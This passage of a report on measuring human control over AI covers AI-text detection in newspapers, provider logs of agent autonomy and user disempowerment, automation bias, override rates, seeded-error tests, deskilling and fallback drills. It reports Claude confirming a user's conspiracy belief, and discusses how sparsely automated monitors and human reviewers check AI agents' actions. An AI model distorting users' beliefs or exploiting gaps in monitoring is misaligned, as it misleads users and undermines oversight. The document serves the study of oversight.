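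Most of what secrecy hides is information that an indicator of control would need: how many targets an AI system proposed, how many a person rejected, how long each review took, and how often the person had any other source of information. Suppose a ministry discloses that it has one AI targeting system and that an officer approves every target. If the system proposes ten targets a day, one officer working eight hours has 48 minutes for each. If it proposes 1,000, the officer has less than 30 seconds for each, but the public entry would be the same.

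There is good reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who knew how long a review takes could try to overwhelm the reviewers. This is a reason not to publish the figures during a conflict, but a much weaker reason not to collect them or show them to auditors or legislators with security clearance.

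## Measured use: samples of media content and logs from AI providers

An organisation can misreport its use of AI because it doesn't know about all of it, was asked a vague question, or doesn't want to disclose it. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying the traces that people and AI systems leave, such as published articles, chat transcripts and download records. They then have to interpret these traces, and they increasingly use AI systems to do it.

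### Correcting an AI detector

To measure AI text in the press, researchers collect a sample of articles and run each one through a detector, a program that estimates whether a text was written by AI or a human. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the share of articles flagged can differ from the share AI wrote.

Let t be the true share of AI articles, s the detector's sensitivity, and f its false-positive rate, the share of human articles it wrongly flags. Then:

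share flagged = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate flags 12% of articles, the true share of AI-written articles is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 11%. In a sample of 1,000 articles, the detector catches 102 of the 114 AI-written articles and wrongly flags 18 of the 886 human-written ones.

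This corrects the total but can't show whether any single article was written by AI. About 15% of the flagged articles were written by humans, so an editor could not fairly discipline a reporter based on a flag alone. When AI text is rare, the correction is also sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the detector flags only 3% of articles, the corrected estimate is 1.1% with a false-positive rate of 2%, but zero with a rate of 3%.

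Researchers can measure the false-positive rate fairly easily by testing the detector on articles from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sensitivity is harder to measure because new models write differently and some writers edit out the signs of AI use. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the same 12% flag rate would mean that AI wrote 17% of all articles. If nobody retests the detector, the measured share could therefore stay steady while the true share rises.

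Creston Brooks and two colleagues applied this approach to part of the open web in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). Their detectors, set to flag only 1% of older articles, flagged over 5% of new ones in English. Correcting for the 1% false-positive rate leaves at least 4%.

### AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or about 9.1% in total.

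False positives can explain very little of this. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. This check mattered because two members of the team had introduced Pangram in earlier work. Pangram's sensitivity is less certain. In a sample of articles, a rival detector's results matched 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. If Pangram detects 80% of articles with AI text, the true share is about 11%.

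The audit covers one summer, so it cannot show a trend for newspapers overall. The flagged share of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. The 2022 figure is no higher than the false-positive rate, so those flags may all be errors, but the 2025 figure is too high for errors alone to explain. Guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, accounted for much more of the AI use than regular columnists did.

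AI text probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what newspapers publish, because papers with larger circulations use less of it. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. Someone who read equal numbers of articles from each group would find AI text in about 5.5% of them.

Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. An indicator based on disclosure labels would have missed more than 95% of these cases. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

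Editors also seem to have let many errors through. The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found invented or false claims in 41 of the first group and five of the second. AI use is more common at small papers, which may have fewer people to check any article, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Still, the fact that a person published an article clearly doesn't guarantee that anyone reviewed it carefully.

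### Who chooses what people see

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would reveal little about who controls what audiences read. An algorithm may be choosing among articles that people wrote, and an editor who orders an AI-written weather report, checks it and decides where to put it still controls that page.

Mixed articles pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. They made up 43% of the flagged newspaper articles, and Russell and colleagues could not tell whether AI had only polished a reporter's sentences or had supplied the argument.

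Data from recommendation systems would help show how much an algorithm decides what people watch. The most basic figure is the share of viewing time that starts with an automated recommendation instead of a search, a subscription or a link from a friend. But a recommendation may offer people what they would have chosen anyway. To estimate its influence, a platform could give a random group of users a feed in date order and compare what they watch with what other users watch.

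Another useful measure is whether people can change what the algorithm shows them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user. If few people choose it, they may prefer the personalised feed or may not know the alternative exists. A platform could find out which by showing a random group of users a clear choice between the two feeds. It would also have to let outsiders examine the results, since it has a commercial interest in them.

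### How long agents work alone

AI companies hold the best records of what people delegate to their systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Some came through Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and others through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products.

One measure was the length of a Claude Code turn, meaning how long it works before it stops. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The long turns matter more for an indicator of unattended work, but their length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy because a faster model can do the same job in less time.

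Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, attributes the difference to trust building gradually, and partly to users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The difference may also arise because people who dislike working this way stop using the product. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations.

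Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. They would therefore seem to exercise less control than beginners if measured by approvals, but more if measured by interruptions. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may well have more control than someone who approves every step without reading it, a habit that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue". Logs record approvals but don't show whether the user was paying attention.

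The measured automation rate also depends on the product sampled. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's first study of the economic uses of Claude, 43% of use was automation, in which AI performs a task directly, and 57% was collaboration. But eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that in a later study, nearly 80% of business use through the API was automated. If a company gains business customers faster than consumers, its overall automation rate will rise even if nobody changes how they work, so analysts need to track the two groups separately.

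### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

Researchers can also use logs to look for harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

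A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, appeared to send its words unchanged, and came back for the next message. Claude's judgement could replace the user's in such cases, but the messages might still express what the user wanted to say.

A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as technical questions. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against him. Severe distortion of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships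 and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actual distortion of actions in 0.018%. They consider these likely lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

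This is plausible, but it assumes that the classifier raises few false alarms. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it counted as severe reality distortion. The published validation does not rule out such an error rate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

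Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more positively than average, so satisfaction scores would be a poor way to detect this problem.

The study measures disempowerment, which is narrower than loss of control over an institution. Under the study's definition, losing a skill counts only if the person needs that skill to understand the world or act on her values. A loan officer who forgot how to assess applications might not count, although her bank would be less able to work without AI.

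### Tools that let agents act

An agent needs tools to do anything beyond producing text. Many developers connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A package of tools, called an MCP server, might let an agent search a database, edit files or send money.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 of these tools from public sources. A Claude model sorted them into tools for perceiving (such as reading data), reasoning and acting. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

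Tools for acting rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Many of the new downloads were of general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The rise is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can change things, though the 27% figure comes from the month the standard was released, when there were few tools to download.

It is weaker evidence of what the agents did. Download counts were available for only about a fifth of the packages, and they can differ from actual use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day may download the same package 30 times a month, while a company that keeps its own copy may not appear in the counts. Stein also had to assume that each installation used every tool in the package equally. If a package contains one tool for reading files and three for changing them, someone who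 only reads files adds three times as much to the "acting" total as to the "perceiving" one.

Financial authorities are particularly interested in payments, and the work was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. The number of packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This may simply reflect the growth in public tools of all kinds, which increased at about the same rate, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000.

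The method is best at showing early what developers are trying out. It will become less informative as general tools spread, because an agent can use the same browser to order a book or move someone's savings. A bank could learn more from its own records by labelling the payments that agents start and counting how many of them a person stopped.

### How much AI research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure delegation within its own research. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the company's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

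Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

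If the same model rated both months by the same rules, it cannot have overrated much of the February work, because the result that month was below 1%. But the August records probably contain more tasks on the border between AL3 and AL4, where mistakes are more likely. A modest improvement could also push many tasks over that border at once, so the index might jump even if daily work changed gradually. Publishing the share at every level would make this easier to judge. Anthropic could also ask outside raters to score a random sample from each month without telling them the month.

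A person still supervises work at AL4, but the index measures delegation and doesn't show how closely that person supervises. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand were flagged, which implies a total of at least 50 million a week. On those figures, people see no more than about one transcript in a million by this route.

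The low number of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. No one can tell which without knowing the monitor's sensitivity.

In November 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). This supports the view that AI is speeding up research, but it does not verify the 26% figure. AI could lead a quarter of all tasks and still save little time if the slowest tasks depended on people.

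Anthropic removed some of the key findings before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

### When AI does the measuring

AI classifiers make these studies possible, since no research team could read 1.5 million conversations. They also protect privacy, because people don't need to see individual transcripts. But a classifier can miss the same problems as the system it is judging. If Claude fails to detect that it is flattering a user, another Claude model may fail to detect it too.

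Checking a classifier with a model from a different company would help, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. A random sample rated by people is a better check, but it cannot show that a classifier is very accurate if the raters disagree on the right answer. When Stein's experts sorted tools by field of work, their agreement with one another scored only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

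Replacing the classifier can also change the results, because a newer model may apply the same instructions differently. Researchers can run the old and new versions on the same records for a while, as they would when changing a survey question. They can also keep a fixed set of old transcripts and have every new model rate them. Since the transcripts stay the same, any change in the ratings must come from the model.

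### Whose use is missing

Stein compares several sources of data on AI use, and the share of computer and mathematical work varies greatly among them.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Computer and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | January–September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | Estimated usage | 36.6% |
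| Claude API | November 2025 | API use | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models | May–November 2025 | Tokens (pieces of text) | 58.0% |
| Public MCP tools | November 2024–February 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in units, dates and methods. But programmers and people looking for recipes also tend to use different products, so no single company's logs can represent AI use in general. An authority that wanted a national figure would need several providers to count the same things in the same way.

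Anthropic has published the dataset behind its studies of economic use, so outsiders can reanalyse the results. But the dataset doesn't include the conversations, so they can't check whether Claude classified them correctly. A provider could let accredited auditors rate a small sample of conversations on its own premises, with personal details removed.

Even full access to every provider's logs would miss models that organisations run on their own computers. If a bank moved its loan system from Claude to a freely available model on its own servers, the system would no longer appear in Anthropic's logs, though the bank would be delegating as much as before. Armed forces have especially strong reasons to run models privately, so provider logs are likely to be least informative about defence.

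An organisation can search its own machines instead. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that employees use without permission. It looks for configuration files, which can reveal an agent even when the agent is not running. The version tested read only the files in a user's profile, so it missed tools set up within individual projects. A bank can use such a search to find where agents are installed, but it still needs records of their actions to know what it has delegated to them.

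## Tests of whether human approval amounts to control

Most registers and surveys count a decision as human if a person signs it. A loan officer who studies an application for an hour leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" without opening the file. To tell them apart, a bank has to find out what each officer does when the AI system is wrong, and whether each could still do the work without it.

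### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

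| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

The wrong suggestions may not have caused all these errors, since the radiologists could have misjudged some of the mammograms without them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a better measure. Reviewers give their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, and researchers count how often they change a correct judgement after seeing a wrong output.

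*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target before receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers measure how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better matched to its reliability.

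Military training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the public took part in an earlier experiment, and people may have learned more about AI between the two. The cadets were also volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, which is very different from choosing targets in a war.

Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. They would have scored well on a test that only counted how often people disagree with a machine.

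Automation bias seems to be weaker when experts do their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. The radiologists showed automation bias despite being experts, which is a reason not to rely too much on this pattern, although their AI product was simulated.

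A more accurate AI system could also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong may therefore understate how often people miss errors from a system that is nearly always right.

### Making it easier to disagree

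Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. Half the participants saw a supposed AI system's assessment before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterwards. The assessment was always wrong, and it made judgements less accurate, particularly when participants saw it first.

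Public bodies usually show officials the system's advice before asking for their decision. Agudo and colleagues describe a typical process in which the system displays its assessment and an official clicks one button to confirm it or another to modify it. The official never has to form an independent view. Asking officials for their own view before showing them the assessment is a fairly simple remedy, but it takes longer, which removes some of the reason for using the system.

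The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A bank could therefore weaken human review by making loan officers fill in a long form whenever they disagree with an AI system.

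Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. If a system refuses a loan because a payslip is missing, an officer can check that in seconds. If it refuses because the applicant's spending resembles that of past defaulters, the officer has little to check, and the explanation may only make the refusal seem better justified.

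### What an override rate can mean

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the responsible person changes or rejects, is much easier to collect than experimental results. RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia's prisons, shows how hard the override rate is to interpret.

RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm himself or others in prison, or break the terms of a temporary release. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their findings, from which a statistical formula calculates a risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 100 "validators" then decided whether the level fitted the information. Prison authorities use the result when deciding on leave and parole.

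Staff contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses, according to the magazine *Telos*, which cites the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agreed with the tool "in 95% of cases, if not more".

Two very different offices could both have an override rate of 3.2%.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Good system, attentive staff | Poor system, inattentive staff |
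|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 14 | 12 |
| All overrides | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 16 | 192 |

Staff catch 90% of the errors in the first office and 10% in the second. Telling the two offices apart requires a separate measure of how often the system is wrong, in addition to the override rate.

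Agudo and colleagues point out that only 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi classified as high risk went on to reoffend. The tool did better than this figure suggests, because reoffending was fairly rare. AlgorithmWatch reports, from the same official data, that RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who reoffended and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. Together these figures imply that about 11% of all the prisoners reoffended, but only about 5% of those with a low rating, so the ratings were informative even though most of the warnings were false.

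The tool also misses many serious cases. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia for the Catalan government, found that the full assessment gave a high rating to only 28% of the prisoners who later reoffended violently. The rest were rated medium or low.

Staff therefore had many errors to catch, but could catch them only if something in the prisoner's file or behaviour pointed to the right answer. Reoffending is hard for anyone to predict. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts, and an official who knows of no better prediction may be right to accept the tool's. Dribia's audit examined the algorithm's results but not the procedures that staff follow afterwards, so it cannot show whether the overrides helped.

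Some evidence suggests that people and risk assessment algorithms work well together. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) reports that people predicted reoffending more accurately with algorithmic support. The published version, by Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), identifies the algorithm as a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Co-author Antonio Andrés Pueyo helped create the original RisCanvi, so a replication by outsiders would be useful. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work that found such assessments are most accurate when trained professionals can overrule the model.

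Officials who are allowed to overrule a model may still have little incentive to do so. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish officials have strong personal reasons to agree with the algorithm. An official who departs from it has to justify the decision to superiors in writing. If a prisoner then commits a crime on leave, people blame the official, whereas they would treat the crime as a failure of the procedure if the official had followed the algorithm. This is a legal and sociological argument, not a measurement of what officials do, but it can be checked. If fear of blame matters, officials should raise a prisoner's risk level much more often than they lower it, so authorities should publish the number of overrides in each direction.

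The override rate can also miss disagreement. The prison service that reviews the risk level also enters the information behind it. If a psychologist thinks the level is too high, she may be able to score one of the less clear-cut risk factors more generously, and the record will then show agreement with the algorithm.

Ben Green makes a more general criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that many of these policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, although the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. The policies then create a false sense of security and make it easier for vendors and policymakers to avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

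The first part of his argument looks a little too strong, given the better results for experts and cadets. The second part holds even if many reviewers are good at their jobs. If nobody measures how many errors reviewers catch, a vendor can point to the human reviewer whether that person catches 90% of errors or 10%.

### Seeding errors on purpose

A seeded-error test measures this directly. The tester slips known errors into the work that reviewers approve and counts how many they catch.

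Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for many years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, a message reveals the test. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener without anyone carrying a weapon through security.

The same method could separate the two offices in the table. Suppose each receives 50 seeded errors. Staff in the first office catch 45, or 90%, and staff in the second catch five, or 10%. The offices can then estimate how many real errors their systems make:

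real errors ≈ real errors caught / share of seeded errors caught

The first office caught 18 real errors, and 18/0.9 is 20. The second caught 20, and 20/0.1 is 200. To use the formula, someone has to check which overrides were justified, but that means reviewing only 32 decisions instead of 1,000.

The estimate is accurate only if staff catch seeded errors at the same rate as real ones. If staff in the first office catch 90% of the seeded errors but only 45% of the real ones, because the real ones are subtler, the system makes 40 errors per 1,000 rather than the estimated 20. Testers tend to invent errors that are easy to imagine, such as an income with an extra zero. They are less likely to invent a system that gradually starts refusing good applicants from one district. Reusing errors the system made in the past partly solves this problem, because those errors are realistic.

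Testers should also measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. Otherwise a loan officer can score 100% by rejecting every recommendation. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, so if testers seed so many errors that finding one becomes routine, they will measure a level of attention that reviewers do not have on an ordinary day.

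The test needs more safeguards outside an airport because a false refusal could reach a real applicant, whereas a false weapon simply disappears from the screen. A bank can avoid this by using invented applications and removing them before any letter goes out, though officers may learn to recognise them.

A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warned that institutions can fail to act even on errors they detect. Airports avoid much of this problem because flagging a suspicious bag is part of a screener's job and takes little effort or risk. An official who would have to write a report and risk her reputation may spot an error and approve the decision anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists authority among the conditions for real oversight, meaning that reviewers must be able to override the system without harming their careers,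 even when managers judge them by how many cases they process. It also recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

A good test would therefore follow each seeded error to the final decision. If officers privately mark 80% of the errors as suspicious but formally reject only 30%, more training in spotting errors will not help much. The bank would do better to change what happens to people who object.

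### Losing the skill to work without AI

Reviewers who no longer do a task themselves may get worse at it. They would then be less able to catch errors, and the organisation would struggle if the AI system stopped working.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covers 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they found at least one in only 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI, a drop of about one patient in every 17.

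The observational study of 1,443 examinations did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the fall could have other causes. For example, patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no clear loss of skill in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases. The study measured skill by the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

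| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after its removal differed significantly from those before.

This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Lancet study. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so gains from ordinary practice over many months could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

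The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian team tested them after the AI system had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people go back to working alone. If so, both results could be right.

The Lancet design is more relevant to an organisation preparing for a sudden failure, because staff would have had no time to practise. The Norwegian design is closer to a planned return to human work over several months.

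AI might even improve skills if people learn from it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better without it than doctors trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### What a fallback drill would measure

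Fallback capacity is the demonstrated ability to run a function without the AI system for a stated time. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. That assessment requires evidence of fallback capacity, which an organisation can get by deliberately switching the system off.

The first thing to measure is how much work people can do without AI. Suppose a bank receives 400 loan applications a day and its staff can decide 250 without AI. The backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 750, or three days' work, after five days. If the bank promises an answer within three days, it can manage without AI for about five days.

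A test also has to measure mistakes, since tired staff could keep up by approving everything. This takes many ordinary cases. A clinic would need about 820 examinations before adopting AI and another 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in the Lancet study. A bank can learn more from fewer cases by mixing in old applications for which several senior officers have already agreed on the right answer. If it gave its staff the same kind of test before it adopted AI, it can also tell whether they have got worse.

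Managers can inflate a drill's results by holding it in a quiet week, announcing it a month ahead, or borrowing experienced officers from other branches. An unannounced drill with the staff on duty gives a more accurate result. To protect its customers, the bank can let the AI system run out of the officers' sight and have someone look into large disagreements between the system and the officers before any decision takes effect.

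In medicine, a drill may give patients worse care than normal. The Norwegian figures suggest starting with experienced doctors. The AI system made no significant difference to how many growths they found, so switching it off for a few of their examinations would probably do little harm. Inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI, so a clinic could test them on recorded examinations instead.

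A bank that passes a drill this year may fail the next one if its older officers retire, so it has to repeat the drill. Each drill also gives staff some practice at deciding applications themselves, which helps preserve the skill the bank is measuring.

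## Case reports: what monitoring missed

A fallback drill tests a single organisation. When a whole monitoring system fails, the best evidence usually comes from an official inquiry, because investigators can read the ratings, minutes and internal reports that staff had at the time. But inquiries are biased, because investigators look for warnings that came before a disaster and seldom for similar warnings that no disaster followed. A sign that looks obvious in their report may have been one of hundreds of similar signs.

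### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and its members' economies, partly to warn them of danger. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examines how well it did this from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators, who work independently of IMF management, found that the IMF gave few clear warnings and that its main message was continued optimism.

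Since 2001, IMF staff had run a "Vulnerability Exercise" to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, they rated every country that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. This would be weak evidence that the exercise worked if they had rated most other countries the same way.

The exercise did not cover advanced economies, where the crisis began. Some senior staff and board members had suggested including them as early as 2003–04. The evaluators could not fully establish why these economies were left out, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell the governments concerned. In 2009, staff applied a new version to data available in 2006, and it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risk. They had designed the new version after seeing where the crisis struck, so its ratings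 are only weak evidence that a version designed before the crisis would have worked.

Other parts of the IMF had noticed the danger. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* described many of the relevant risks, though in general terms and under reassuring headlines. In a later survey, almost half of respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used it. In August 2005, the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF posted his speech on its website but did not change its work programme.

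Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In 2007, IMF staff noted their size but called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". The IMF then left Iceland without a head of mission for about six months.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that a lack of data was a problem but not a core reason for the failure. Staff ignored or misread figures they already had, including the growth in credit. They were a close-knit group who mostly believed that markets in rich countries could regulate themselves, and several senior staff felt that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". The IMF (2011) responded that the evaluators should have emphasised supervisors' resistance to sharing data on globally important institutions. Better data might well have helped the IMF identify the weakest banks. But in April 2008, without any additional access to data,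 its staff estimated that losses could reach $1 trillion, so they could have given a much stronger general warning.

### British pension funds in 2022

Many British employers used to promise pensions based on salary and length of service. Pension schemes estimate what these promises cost today, mostly using interest rates on gilts (British government bonds). When those rates fall, the estimated cost rises. To protect themselves, many schemes invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold assets whose value rises and falls with the cost of the pensions. The funds often borrowed to buy gilts, so the schemes had more money left to invest in shares.

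Borrowing made the funds vulnerable to a sudden rise in interest rates, because gilt prices fall when rates rise. Suppose a fund has £100 million from pension schemes and borrows £200 million, so it holds gilts worth £300 million, three times its own money. If gilts lose a fifth of their value, its holdings fall to £240 million. It still owes £200 million, so its own money falls to £40 million and its holdings are six times that amount. To get back to three times, it must either raise £40 million from the schemes or sell £120 million of gilts, half its holdings. If many funds sell at once, gilt prices fall further and the funds have to sell more.

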